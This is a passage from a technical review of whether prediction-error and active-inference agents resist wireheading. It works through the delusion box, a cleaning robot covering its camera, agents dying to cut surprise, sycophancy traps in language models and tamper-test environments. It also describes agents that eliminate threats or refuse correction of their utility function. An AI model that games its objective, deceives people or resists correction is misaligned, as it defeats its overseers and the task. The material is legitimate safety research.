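Seth, Millidge and colleagues, in *Curious Inferences*, therefore appeal to information gain. Leaving the room raises prediction error at first, but what the agent learns outside lets it predict better later. An agent that minimises expected free energy over a long period will accept the temporary increase. Seth and colleagues say that the information-gain term follows naturally from the mathematics and doesn't have to be added separately. Yet three of these four researchers had argued in the same year, in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, that the term comes from how theorists define expected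 free energy.

Sun and Firestone object that "the long term" could mean a day or a lifetime, so the reply is compatible with almost any behaviour. They also point to people who replay a favourite song they know by heart and to a dying patient who takes a long-planned trip, cases where there is little future prediction to improve. Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain the details of riding rollercoasters or reading poetry, but they regard the free energy principle as a framework for generating testable models, not a hypothesis that one test could refute.

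In *Predictive Processing*, Klein (2020) argues that the theory struggles to explain motivation because it has no desires, drives or reward signals. In his earlier paper, *What do predictive coders want?*, he argued that the proposed solutions either don't fit the evidence or require too much computation. One source of the extra computation is the long list of exceptions that Junker and colleagues described for the thirsty agent.

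An engineer can easily accept the critics' point, because the cleaning robot already has separate preferences, C. But the robot then avoids a dark room because of those preferences, and only if the room fails to satisfy them. If the robot can produce its preferred readings itself, it has no reason to leave.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) models an agent that can alter its own inputs. Every observation passes through a "delusion box" on its way from the world to the agent. At first the box passes everything on unchanged. But each of the agent's actions has two parts, one that affects the world and one that is a program for the box, so the agent can replace its observations with any others.

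Ring and Orseau compare four idealised agents with different utility functions. Like AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, these agents consider every environment that a computer program could produce, give each a prior probability, and discard those inconsistent with their observations. No real computer could do this, but the idealisation rules out limited intelligence as the reason an agent tampers with its inputs.

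| Agent | What it gets utility from | Constant use of the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward in each observation, between 0 and 1 | Yes |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show the goal has been reached, the sooner the better | Yes |
| Prediction-seeking | Correctly predicting its next observation | Yes |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out possible environments | No |

The reinforcement-learning agent can program the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. Let $P$ be the probability it gives to the existence of a box, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects from acting honestly. Trying to use the box is worth at least $P$, because it pays 1 if the box exists. Acting honestly is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, even if the agent would earn a perfect reward in every world without a box. Using the box is therefore better once

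$$P > P\bar r + (1-P), \quad\text{that is,}\quad P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

An agent that averages 0.5 by honest work will use the box by the time it is 67% sure that one exists. An agent that averages 0.9 may wait until it is 91% sure. A higher honest reward delays tampering but does not prevent it, because the threshold is below 100% unless the honest reward is already perfect. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to reach this threshold.

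For the goal-seeking agent, each step of delay halves the value of reaching the goal. If a string of two observations would satisfy the goal, and producing it without the box would take five steps, using the box is better once $P$ exceeds $2^{2-5}$, or 1/8. The more steps the box would save, the less confidence the agent needs to use it.

The prediction-seeking agent is the closest of the four to the agent in the dark room. It predicts whichever observation it finds most probable, and each mistake rules out at least half of the remaining probability. It therefore makes roughly $n$ mistakes before it identifies an environment with a prior probability of $2^{-n}$. Suppose the true environment has a prior probability of $2^{-1000}$, while all environments containing a delusion box have a combined probability of $2^{-10}$. The agent could make about 1,000 mistakes before it identified the true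 environment, but only about ten before it learned that there was a box. It would then program the box to produce predictable observations and stop learning about the world. This avoids more mistakes when the world is more complicated.

The knowledge-seeking agent has the opposite incentive. It tries to minimise the total probability of the environments that fit its history. If it writes the observations itself, they fit every environment that contains a box, so the total can't fall below $2^{-10}$ in the example. Observing the real world could reduce the total towards $2^{-1000}$. Ring and Orseau make this argument for an agent that already knows its environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly. They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence.

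Ring and Orseau describe their results as "statements" supported by "arguments", with proofs only where possible, and Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, agrees that the arguments fall short of complete proofs. Their argument about the predictor applies only indirectly to active inference, because the predictor has no prior preferences. Any predictable sequence meets its objective, whereas an active-inference agent would need a sequence that also matched its prior preferences, C. An agent that writes its own inputs would have little difficulty producing one.

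The result for the knowledge-seeking agent is more encouraging for active inference, since expected free energy also rewards information gain. Information gain may be the better measure of knowledge. Ring and Orseau's environments are deterministic programs, so every unexpected observation rules out some possible environments. In a world with real randomness, an agent that sought improbable histories could get one by watching static on a television. If an agent knows the static is random, its expected information gain from watching is zero. But an active-inference agent also has preferences, and either these or information gain may prevail. Hibbard objects that the knowledge-seeking agent's utility is very specialised, whereas people will want agents for many purposes.

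### Agents that have something to lose

In Ring and Orseau's second model, the environment can also read and rewrite the agent's program, so the agent can in effect die. This makes an agent that controls its own inputs less likely to be harmless, even if it is useless.

They first consider a case where the reinforcement-learning agent can only be replaced by a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and programs the box to give no reward. The original agent gets a reward of 1 at every step as long as its program survives, so the best reward maximiser behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive.

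The prediction-seeking agent also tries to survive, but this is harder for it than for the reinforcement-learning agent, which can falsify its reward, leave its other observations intact and so still detect threats. The predictor has to replace all its observations with predictable ones, so it can't learn about dangers without observing the real world again and making prediction errors. Ring and Orseau suspect that it may find the box appealing anyway.

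Goal-seeking agents face a similar conflict, and one likely result is that the agent finds somewhere safe before using the box. Ring and Orseau list hiding, negotiating and eliminating threats as ways to become safe. An engineer who comes to repair the sensors would be a threat in this sense.

### Covering the lens

The cleaning robot shows how preferences and curiosity combine. Suppose it can also cover its lens with a picture of a clean floor, so that the camera always registers "clean". Someone has spilled coffee, and the robot is certain the floor is dirty. The expected free energy of each action depends on what the robot's preferences are about and whether its model is correct.

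| Preferences and model | Scrub | Wait | Cover the lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences over readings, correct model | 0.57 | 2.70 | **0.05** |
| Preferences over the floor, correct model | **0.46** | 3.32 | 3.00 |
| Preferences over the floor, no covered lens in the model | 0.46 | 3.32 | **0.38** |

In the first row, C gives a "clean" *reading* a probability of 0.95. The picture always produces that reading, so the risk is −ln 0.95, or about 0.05, and the ambiguity is zero. The robot covers the lens even though it knows that the floor will stay dirty. *Controlled Optimism* describes planning as assuming the desired observation and then inferring which behaviour would most reliably produce it. Here that behaviour is covering the lens, which gives a "clean" reading every time, while scrubbing gives one 74% of the time.

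Information gain is not enough to make the robot choose scrubbing over covering. Scrubbing has an information gain of 0.248 and covering has none, but scrubbing's pragmatic value is lower by 0.766. Even if the robot were 50/50 uncertain about the floor and scrubbing fully resolved that uncertainty, the information gain would be only ln 2, or 0.693, which is still less than 0.766.

It could help in other circumstances. Once the floor is clean, an uncovered camera still reads "dirty" 10% of the time, and covering it improves the pragmatic value by only 0.29 per step. A robot that could also see people, pets and furniture might easily learn more than that at each step, and would then leave the lens uncovered. But as it got to know the building, it would have less to learn, and covering the lens would eventually become the better choice.

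In the second row, the designer gives a clean *floor* a preferred probability of 0.95. Scrubbing leaves the floor clean with probability 0.8, which gives a risk of 0.14. Adding the camera's usual ambiguity of 0.325 gives a total of 0.46. Covering the lens with the picture no longer helps, because the robot's model distinguishes the picture from the floor and predicts that the floor will stay dirty. The risk is then −ln 0.05, or 3.00.

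Even this robot has a small incentive to tamper. Covering the lens scores 3.00, which is better than the 3.32 for waiting, because a camera that always gives the same reading has no ambiguity. If the floor were already clean, covering would score 0.05 and waiting 0.38, so a robot that planned only one step ahead would clean the floor and then cover the lens. A robot that planned further ahead and expected more spills would have some reason to leave the lens uncovered. A designer could also drop the penalty for ambiguity, as Millidge and colleagues did in the free energy of the expected future. Covering and waiting would then score the same.

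A reward maximiser makes the same choices about the coffee. If it receives a reward of 1 for a "clean" reading, it covers the lens, because covering has an expected reward of 1 and scrubbing 0.74. If it receives 1 for a clean floor according to a correct model, it scrubs, because scrubbing has an expected reward of 0.8 and covering 0. Replacing reward with expected free energy therefore doesn't change the agent's choice here, which depends on whether the objective concerns the reading or the floor.

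### Utilities computed from a model

In response to Ring and Orseau, Hibbard proposed the same remedy for utility maximisers. His agent first infers a model of the world from its experience, and computes its utility from the state of that model instead of from its observations. He illustrates this with his dogs, which are out of sight but which he believes are resting in the kitchen. He cares about how they are, not about what he can see, and he wouldn't want to be deluded about them because he could then fail to look after them.

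Hibbard takes the single most probable model and averages the utility over the hidden states that might have produced the agent's history. If the cleaning robot gets a utility of 1 for a clean floor and 0 for a dirty one, this reduces to

$$u(h) = P(\text{floor is clean} \mid h),$$

where the history $h$ includes the robot's actions as well as its observations. Suppose the robot is 50/50 about the floor and then reads "clean". With an uncovered lens, its utility rises to 0.9. With the picture in place, it stays at 0.5, because the reading would have been "clean" anyway. The robot can tell these cases apart only because its history includes having covered the lens. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence (2014)* restates the idea and stresses that the utility must depend on the agent's whole history, since the model does.

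The agent has to learn its model, so the designer must write the utility function before knowing what the model will contain. Hibbard suggests that the designer supply specifications, such as descriptions, images or sounds, for the agent to match to structures in its model. He acknowledges that a specification may match nothing, in which case the agent fails or keeps looking. It may also match the wrong thing. If the designer specified a clean floor with a set of photographs, a picture placed over the agent's camera lens might match them better than any real floor.

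Hibbard supports his proposal with two worked examples but says he has not proved it for a broad class of agents. He does prove, under some common assumptions, that an agent able to change its own utility function will choose not to. He illustrates the intuition in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), where he says he avoids methamphetamine because his model of the world predicts that addiction would stop him valuing his health and his wife, as he does now. But an agent that protects its utility function in this way would have the same reason to stop its designer from correcting a badly written one.

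### Acting rationally on a wrong model

Preferences over the floor protect the robot only if its model includes the possibility of a covered lens. In the third row of the table, the model omits this possibility. The robot assumes that its camera is always 90% accurate, and it has come to believe that covering the lens cleans the floor. It therefore expects a clean floor if it covers the lens, with a risk of 0.05 and an ambiguity of 0.325. The total is about 0.38, which is lower than the total for scrubbing, so the robot prefers to cover the lens.

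The robot could acquire this belief by trying the picture once. Suppose it starts with no idea whether the action cleans floors, and so assigns a probability of 0.5 to the floor being clean afterwards. Each "clean" reading multiplies the odds by nine, so after five readings the odds are 59,049 to 1 and the robot is almost certain that the floor is clean. Its goal is a clean floor, not self-deception, and it updates its beliefs correctly given its model, but that model contains no other explanation for the readings.

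Hibbard acknowledges that his agents need accurate models, but he thinks that inaccurate ones would cause simpler failures first. For example, someone who mistook a pistol for a hair dryer might shoot themselves while drying their hair. But an agent that mistakes a picture for a floor might not notice any consequence of its mistake, because the picture gives it only evidence that it was right.

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses a theory from economics to study this kind of loop. The agent can consider only a limited set of models, which may not include the true one. It settles on the models with the smallest KL divergence from the data that its own actions produce, then takes the best action according to those models. An action is stable, and is called a Berk-Nash equilibrium, if the data it produces support a belief that makes the same action look best.

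Covering the lens meets this definition if the robot faces the same choice after each spill. With the picture in place, the true probability of a "clean" reading is 1. The robot's model gives that reading a probability of 0.9 if the floor is clean and 0.1 if it is dirty, so the divergences from the truth are 0.105 and 2.303. The robot settles on the clean-floor hypothesis because its divergence is smaller, and covering the lens then looks better than scrubbing. That divergence is still above zero, so the model is misspecified by Xu and colleagues' criterion. A robot that checked its model might notice this, since 50 "clean" readings in a row would have a probability of only about 0.005 if its camera were right 90% of the time.

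Xu and colleagues apply the theory to language models. A model trained on human approval may be unable to distinguish approval from accuracy. If it agrees with users and they approve, it treats their approval as evidence that agreeing was correct. Xu and colleagues prove that, depending on the rewards, such an agent can settle into flattery or keep switching between behaviours. They also prove that some forms of deception can persist however large the real penalties are, because the agent's beliefs never come to reflect those penalties. Their behavioural experiments on six families of language models show patterns that match these predictions. This is evidence that the theory describes the models' behaviour, but other internal causes could produce the same patterns.

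Their agents maximise utility, so the trap can arise without a reward-free objective, and adopting one would not remove it. Xu and colleagues recommend designing an agent's beliefs as well as its rewards, so that it cannot represent the beliefs that would justify unsafe actions. A designer could, for example, prevent the robot from believing that pictures clean floors. The robot would then scrub, but the designer would also have to anticipate tape, mirrors and every other trick. Adding the state of the lens to the model would be a more general solution, but it would cover only tampering that the enlarged model can describe.

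### Seeking prediction error instead of avoiding it

Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, proposes an agent that seeks prediction errors. He means reward prediction errors, the kind that reinforcement learners already use. The agent chooses its own goals and gets a reward of 1 for reaching the one it has chosen. It then picks the goals and actions for which it expects the largest total of reward prediction errors, with later errors discounted. When one adds up the errors along a path, the intermediate value estimates cancel, leaving

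$$U = V - \hat V,$$

where $V$ is the true value of a way of acting and $\hat V$ is the agent's current estimate, held fixed during the calculation. Suppose the agent estimates its prospects in a maze at 0.2 and could achieve 0.7. The maze is then worth 0.5 to it. Once it has mastered the maze and its estimate has risen to 0.7, the maze is worth nothing, and the agent looks for another goal. Goals that are far too hard are also worth nothing, because the agent makes no progress on them.

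An agent that seeks better-than-expected outcomes would have no reason to stay in a dark room, where nothing turns out better than expected. It would also lose its incentive to repeat any one way of tampering with its inputs. The first time it faked success, the result would exceed its estimate, but the estimate would soon rise to match. Unfortunately, a cleaning robot would lose its incentive to clean for the same reason. Gershman considers adding some ordinary value to the agent's objective, so that it still prefers better outcomes after it has learned to predict them. But if a robot's reward depended on its camera, this would also restore a lasting incentive to cover the lens.

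The formula also rewards an agent for estimating its prospects as low, so an agent that could edit its own estimates would gain by lowering them. Gershman doesn't analyse such agents, and he presents the idea as a theory of how people choose goals, not yet as a practical algorithm. He uses the theory to explain why people sometimes avoid information, since someone whose estimate is too high can expect to be disappointed by the truth. He cites people at risk of Huntington's disease, who tend to underestimate their risk and avoid genetic testing.

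## Experiments in simulated environments

The robot that covers its lens is a hypothetical case, worked out only by calculation. Researchers have also trained agents to reduce surprise or expected free energy in small simulated worlds, where they can observe how the agents behave.

### The agent that kept moving down

Champion, Grześ and colleagues (2023) came close to a controlled comparison of agents that minimise prediction error and agents that maximise reward in *Deconstructing deep active inference*. They reviewed eight earlier attempts to build active-inference agents from deep neural networks, judged none of them complete, and built their own agent one component at a time.

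The task uses dSprites, a collection of simple images that each show a square, an ellipse or a heart. The agent sees the image and can move the shape up, down, left or right. Its goal is to move squares to the bottom-left corner and the other shapes to the bottom-right. When a shape crosses the bottom edge, the agent receives a reward that is highest at the correct corner, zero in the middle and negative on the wrong side. If the shape has not crossed the edge after 50 moves, the trial ends with a reward of −1.

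The agent has four networks. An encoder turns the image into a belief about the hidden state, a decoder reconstructs the image from that state, a transition network predicts the next state, and a critic estimates the long-run score of each move. Champion and colleagues trained two versions for 500,000 iterations each, identical except that one critic learned from reward alone and the other from expected free energy.

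The reward version solved the task, both when it always took the move its critic rated best and when it mixed in some random moves. The expected-free-energy version failed both ways because it chose "down" almost every time. Its transition network's predictions were confident for "down" and uncertain for the other three moves, which suggests that the agent had hardly tried them.

An agent that can make only one kind of move does best by moving down. Shapes then cross the bottom edge equally often on the left and right, so the average reward is zero. If the agent only moves left, right or up, the shapes never cross that edge and the reward is −1.

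Some of the failures were engineering problems. Neither version succeeded when it chose moves at random with probabilities based on their scores. Champion and colleagues also built a fuller agent with a fifth network to choose actions. Fourteen of its fifteen variants crashed with numerical errors, and the remaining one, which maximised reward, did no better than chance.

But a further test suggested that the information term caused the "down" habit. Champion and colleagues trained agents on reward for 200,000 iterations and then added the term at different strengths. Even at 1% of its normal strength, the term sharply reduced the agents' rewards. In the journal version (2024), they instead increased the weight on reward. With a deeper critic, increasing the weight from 1 to 1,000 raised the expected-free-energy version's performance from 0.09 to 0.94. The reward version scored 1.0 at both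 weights.

### Hacking or a faulty formula

The information term was supposed to make the agent curious. In the exact theory, expected free energy *subtracts* the information gain. Deep networks cannot usually compute the gain exactly, and Champion and colleagues used an approximation based on a definition that is standard in the field:

$$G \approx D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\,\text{prediction}\,\|\,\text{belief after the image}\,] - \psi r,$$

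where $r$ is the reward and $\psi$ is its weight. This *adds* a divergence. An agent that minimises it will look for images that leave its beliefs where they were.

The cleaning robot in the dark room shows how much the sign matters. With the correct formula, the robot switches on the lamp. With the approximation, the lamp adds 0.51 to the score instead of subtracting 0.37, because a good camera moves the robot's beliefs far from 50/50. Switching the lamp on now scores 2.03 and leaving it off scores 1.54. The robot chooses the lower score and stays in the dark, where it learns almost nothing and its predictions are unlikely to be wrong.

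The term changes from never positive to never negative because of a shortcut in the averaging. The exact formula averages over states and readings together, so a clean floor usually comes with a "clean" reading. The approximation takes one reading and averages over the states the agent had predicted, as if they were independent of the reading. Champion and colleagues tried three variants of the term, which also failed. However, the theory defines information gain as the new belief's divergence from the prediction, and none of the variants, as printed, subtracts this quantity.

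*Deconstructing Deep Active Inference* found a second problem by calculating the information-gain term exactly in small tables. The term gives the wrong result when the agent updates its belief after a reading from a starting point other than the plan's own prediction. Suppose the robot always starts from a 90% belief that the floor is clean, and its camera is useless, so readings never change that belief. A plan that should leave the floor 50/50 then gets an "information gain" of −0.51, and a plan that should leave it 90% clean gets 0, so the agent prefers to go where it already expected to be. The abstract published in *Neural Computation* describes this as losing information instead of gaining it, and leaves the right form of the term as an open question.

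The experiment is weak evidence against active inference as a theory, because the agent was minimising a different quantity from the one the theory specifies. It is better evidence about what happens when a designer gets a prediction objective slightly wrong. In Van Roy's example, the designer assigned the wrong reward to an intermediate step, which someone reading the reward function might notice. Here an approximation introduced the error, which was found only after the agent failed and the failure was investigated at length.

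The "down" agent hacked its objective only if it scored well on it. Moves in dSprites are reliable, so a well-trained network should be able to predict the effect of "left" as accurately as that of "down". An agent that had learned all four moves could then keep the divergence small and also collect the reward. If so, "down" was a bad solution even by the faulty formula, and the agent kept choosing it because it had stopped trying other moves. That looks more like a failure to learn than a hack. Comparing the expected free energy that the two versions achieved would show which it was.

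### Avoiding surprise in unstable worlds

*SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019), short for "surprise minimizing reinforcement learning", trains agents only to avoid surprise, with no prior preferences. During each episode, the agent fits a simple probability model to the states it has seen so far. Its reward at each step is the log-probability that this model gives to the new state, and a standard reinforcement learner maximises the total. The method needs no task reward, but the agent still maximises a score, the negative of its surprise.

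In one version of Tetris, the model tracks how often each cell of the board has been full. A cell that was empty on nine boards out of ten adds 0.11 to the agent's surprise if it is empty again and 2.30 if it is full. The agent can keep its surprise low by clearing rows so that the blocks don't pile up.

Over six training runs on a small Tetris board, an agent trained to minimise prediction error learned to play without dying, matching an agent whose reward penalised dying. In two scenarios from the shooting game Doom, again with six runs, it learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid, with twelve runs for each task, learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff and to stay on a pedestal while the simulation threw boxes at it. Agents that sought novelty instead piled up new patterns of blocks in Tetris and made the humanoid jump off the cliff.

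In other cases, avoiding surprise alone was not enough. On a treadmill, the humanoid learned to jump forward to stay on longer, but it walked well only when Berseth and colleagues added a bonus for novelty. In a maze with pursuing enemies, the agent did not explore enough to find the safe room until the researchers added a bonus for visiting new places.

All these worlds become disordered if the agent does nothing useful. Blocks pile up and enemies keep firing, so the agent needs skill to keep its surroundings predictable, and that skill happens to be what a human player would want. But in a calm world, an agent can avoid surprise by standing still.

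Berseth and colleagues deliberately chose unstable environments and proposed a way to measure how unstable an environment is. They subtracted the entropy of the states a random agent visits from the entropy for a surprise-minimiser and from the entropy for a novelty-seeker, then added the two differences. The sum is negative when disorder comes easily and order takes effort. It was −43.4 for one Doom scenario and −10.4 for Tetris, but +14.3 for the Atari game Berzerk. They expected their method to do poorly on most Atari games. Its successes therefore come from environments where order and success go together, and it is unclear whether a real setting, such as a building with a cleaning robot, is one of them.

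Even in these favourable environments, the agents could keep their surprise low by ending the game quickly. In an appendix on training details, Berseth and colleagues report that the Doom agents learned to do this because a new game put them back in a familiar starting position. The researchers had to make the player invulnerable during training. In Tetris, the agent could lose quickly by stacking its pieces in a single tower. The researchers changed the simulation so that the board reset after a loss but the episode continued, and the agent then had to learn to clear rows.

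The agent's sensors worked correctly and its surprise was low, but it achieved this by dying, which nobody had intended. This is reward hacking, even though the agent had no task reward. The remedy was to patch the environment, as designers of reward maximisers usually do when an agent finds a loophole.

Berseth and colleagues suggest that minimising surprise might help with badly specified rewards, because exploiting a reward usually involves unusual behaviour, which the agent would avoid. This would deter an agent that considers only the next moment. But in their maze experiment, an agent with an exploration bonus accepted more surprise at first, while it looked for the doors, in return for much less surprise in the safe room. An agent this patient could also tolerate the initial surprise of covering its lens to get the predictable view that follows.

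The covered lens would soon be very attractive. For Doom and the humanoid, the model is a normal distribution for each input, and the reward for an input $x$ is

$$-\ln\sigma - \frac{(x-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of what the agent has seen in the episode. If the input freezes, $\sigma$ shrinks towards zero as the frozen frames accumulate. When it falls from 1 to 0.1, the first term rises by 2.30, and it rises by another 2.30 when $\sigma$ reaches 0.01. Unless the programmer sets a minimum for $\sigma$, the reward has no upper limit, and no well-kept room could compete with it. None of the environments had a lens that the agent could cover, so the experiments didn't test this.

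*Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes an agent that can switch between avoiding surprise and seeking it. After each episode, the agent compares the entropy of the states it visited with the entropy that a random agent would produce, and treats a large percentage difference in either direction as a sign of control. It then favours whichever objective gives it more control, so the designer does not need to know in advance whether the world is stable. However, if the agent measured entropy from its own camera, this method would not stop it from tampering. Covering the lens would produce a difference of 100%, because a frozen picture has an entropy of zero.

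### Captured by a noisy television

Many curious agents get their reward from prediction errors, so they seek surprise. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022), a survey of such methods, explains that these agents return to places where something unexpected happened. If an agent can learn to predict what happens there, its errors shrink and it moves on, but if the events are random, the errors never shrink and it keeps returning.

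In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues trained agents to find a goal in a simulated maze, with prediction error as an additional reward. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agents an action that changed the channel at random. The television slowed learning drastically, although some agents reached the goal reliably after much longer training.

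The television keeps attracting the agent because, with ten equally likely channels, every press of the button has a surprise of ln 10, or 2.30, no matter how many times the agent has pressed it. A corridor that the agent has walked down a few times produces almost no surprise. Like the Doom agent that got itself killed, this agent gets a high score for behaviour that nobody wanted, but it does so by seeking prediction errors instead of avoiding them.

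Expected free energy should keep an agent from getting stuck on noise, because it rewards information gain instead of surprise. In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017) compared several knowledge-seeking agents in a small simulated grid that contained a source of noise. The agents that sought improbable observations stayed with the noise, while the one that sought changes in its own beliefs kept exploring.

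That agent had an explicit list of possible worlds and could update its beliefs exactly. An agent that uses a deep network has to estimate how much it will learn, and if it treats noise as learnable, it too will keep watching the television. Champion and colleagues' agent shows how badly such an estimate can go wrong.

### Active inference with a reward inside it

Tschantz and colleagues got better results with deep networks in 2020. Their agent minimises the free energy of the expected future, the alternative to expected free energy that Millidge and colleagues proposed. It trains several networks to predict the effects of its actions, and uses the differences between their predictions to estimate how much it would learn from an action. It then searches for the sequence of actions that best combines learning with preferred outcomes.

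Tschantz and colleagues tested an active-inference agent on Mountain Car, in which a car's engine is too weak to drive straight up a hill, so the agent must first back up the opposite slope to gain speed. The reward comes only at the top. On average over five runs, the agent performed optimally after a single episode. A version that planned for reward alone stayed in the part of the valley that random driving can reach. On a second task with rare rewards, catching a ball in a cup, the agents did about equally well. The active-inference agent also learned quickly on a simulated running robot that received frequent rewards, where there was less need to explore.

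The comparison shows that curiosity helps when rewards are rare. The active-inference agent also had a reward, expressed as a preference for observing high rewards (the simple conversion that Schneider described), so the experiment did not compare agents with and without a reward.

An agent built this way has a reason to tamper with its reward input, and its curiosity might make tampering more likely. The agent that maximised only reward stayed at the bottom of the valley, so it would never have found a loophole at the top of the hill. The active-inference agent visited nearly every combination of position and speed, so it would probably have found any loophole.

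### How much depends on the way preferences are written

Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, removed the reward and wrote the preferences by hand, using a three-by-three grid small enough to examine completely. The agent starts in the top-left corner and should reach the bottom-right. It always sees where it is, but it has to learn what its four actions do. It considers all 256 sequences of four moves, only six of which reach the goal.

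The experiment compared four ways of writing the preferences, which were either hard or soft and used either with or without goal shaping. A hard preference puts nearly all the probability on one square, while a soft one spreads it over several, with more for those nearer the goal. Goal shaping changes the preferences at each step to mark out a route; without it, the agent prefers the final goal from the start. Ten agents of each kind trained for 200 episodes.

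| Preferences | Result |
|---|---|
| Hard, with a marked route | All ten agents succeed from episode 8 onwards |
| Soft, with a marked route | Slower to learn, and some agents still fail in several later episodes |
| Hard, no route | Success drops around episode 50, then at least 60% succeed in most episodes |
| Soft, no route | A sharper drop around episode 50, then a similar recovery, with slightly more time at the goal overall |

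Agents with a marked route learned less about the rest of the grid than agents without one, which eventually found all six routes to the goal. The agents without a marked route might therefore cope better if that route became blocked, even though they were less successful.

The drop around episode 50 comes from a peculiarity of the risk term. A vague prediction is closer to a sharp preference than a confident prediction of the wrong square is. Suppose the agent gives the goal a preferred probability of 0.92 and each of the other eight squares 0.01. At each step, its risk is:

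- 0.08 if it is certain of being at the goal,
- 4.61 if it is certain of being on some other square,
- 1.91 if it has no idea where it will be.

A plan that reaches the goal on the fourth move spends the first three on other squares, so its total risk is 3 × 4.61 + 0.08, or about 13.9. An untried plan, in which the agent cannot predict the outcome of any step, has a total risk of only 7.6. The agent therefore scores the untried plan above one that it has learned will work.

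A reward maximiser with the same preferences would not make this mistake. If its reward at each step is the logarithm of the preferred probability, the successful plan earns −13.9 and the unknown plan has an expected value of −16.4. The active-inference agent prefers the unknown plan because its divergence objective favours uncertainty about where the agent will end up.

Torresan and colleagues point out that favouring unfamiliar plans can be useful, since the agent learns what they do by trying them. Two parts of the design also limited the effect of this preference. The agent's variational free energy counted against unfamiliar plans, and the agent chose each move by adding up the probabilities of all the plans that recommended it, so one overrated plan could not decide the move alone. Still, an agent that gives plans good scores because they are unfamiliar is a poor fit for the cautious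 machine that Wen describes, since it would have an added reason to press an unlabelled switch.

Torresan and colleagues conclude that writing preferences is effectively the same as designing a reward function. Hard and soft preferences correspond to rare and frequent rewards respectively, and designers of reinforcement learners have long used intermediate rewards to guide agents towards a goal. The most reliable agent in the study had been told where to be at every step, which is hardly possible when the designers don't already know how to solve the task. The preferences also concerned the agent's true position, which it always saw correctly, so it could not satisfy them by making its sensors report a false position.

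### Tests built to catch tampering

Other researchers have built environments in which an agent can interfere with its own feedback, but they built them for reward maximisers. AIXIjs, which John Aslanides released in 2017, runs simplified versions of AIXI and related agents in a web browser. One of its demonstrations is a small implementation of Ring and Orseau's delusion box, in which one square of a grid lets the agent change its own sensors so that it always receives an enormous reward. A reward maximiser that plans far enough ahead goes to that square and abandons the task.

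*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a test in which the agent has to water tomatoes, which dry out from time to time. The agent receives reward for every tomato that *looks* watered. One square represents a bucket that the agent can put over its head, which makes all the tomatoes look watered. The environment also keeps a count, hidden from the agent, of the tomatoes that really are watered. Leike and colleagues tried two standard deep reinforcement learners, and both used the bucket.

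Three years later, Ramana Kumar, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind built REALab, a three-dimensional world in which the agent's reward depends on the positions of certain blocks that the agent can push. They designed it because ordinary simulations deliver the reward through a channel that the agent cannot tamper with, whereas a robot's reward has to come from some device or person in the robot's own world.

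Researchers also tested a remedy called decoupled approval, in which a supervisor gives feedback on an action that the agent picks separately from the one it takes. Pushing a block may still corrupt the feedback, but the corrupted feedback no longer favours pushing the block. In REALab, standard agents learned to tamper, while agents with decoupled approval learned the task. The remedy changes how the agent collects feedback, so a designer can reduce tampering without giving up rewards.

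No published experiment appears to have tested an active-inference agent in any of these environments or in newer ones like them. Nobody appears to have compared an agent that minimises expected free energy with a matched reward maximiser when both can tamper with their sensors. This apparent gap is surprising, because supporters of prediction-error minimisation often claim that it would prevent reward hacking, and such a comparison is an obvious way to test that claim.

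### What the missing experiment would need

The two agents would have to share everything except the objective, including the networks for learning about the world, the planner, the method of choosing among plans and the amount of training. The reward should be the logarithm of the preferred probabilities, so that neither agent has a better-specified goal. The objectives then differ only by the information gain, so any difference in tampering must come from that term.

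The cleaning robot's building would be a suitable simulated environment. It needs a floor that keeps getting dirty, a camera that the robot can cover with a picture, and enough other things to look at that leaving the camera uncovered has some value. The experimenter records the true state of the floor, as in the tomato test, and never shows it to the robots. The robots should also have to discover for themselves what the picture does, because real agents are not given a list of ways to cheat.

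It is hard to predict which agent would do better. Curiosity gives the active-inference agent a temporary reason to keep its lens open, but it should also lead the agent to try the picture sooner. A short experiment might therefore test the active-inference agent only during the period when it is least likely to cover its lens. Training would have to continue well after both agents had stopped learning much, and the experimenter should record when each one first covers its lens and how often it does so at the end.

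A second version of the experiment should give both agents goals about the floor instead of the camera. Neither agent then has a good reason to cover the lens if its model is correct. But these agents learn their models from the camera, and a network that has only seen the floor through a lens may represent a picture covering the lens and a clean floor as the same state. The experimenter could give some robots a second source of evidence, such as wheels that slip on wet coffee, and test whether their models can then distinguish the two. If they can, the improvement comes from the model, and a reward maximiser that uses the same model should benefit equally.

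Comparing rates of tampering also requires many training runs. If half of one group tampers and a quarter of the other does, an experimenter needs nearly 60 independently trained agents in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. The studies described here that reported the number of agents used between five and twelve of each kind, which is enough to show that an agent can learn Tetris but too few to compare rates of tampering.

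Champion and colleagues have published their code, and the two versions of their agent already differ only in the information term. Someone could correct that term, then add a fifth move that replaces the camera image with a picture of the shape in its proper corner, and calculate the reward from the image.

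## Evidence from brains and cultured neurons

Animal brains learn quickly and cope with a changing world, but they appear to compute several kinds of prediction error, including one for reward that drugs can exploit. They may therefore not be a working example of the agent engineers hope to build, which would learn and adapt by reducing prediction errors without any reward signal.

### Prediction errors in the visual cortex

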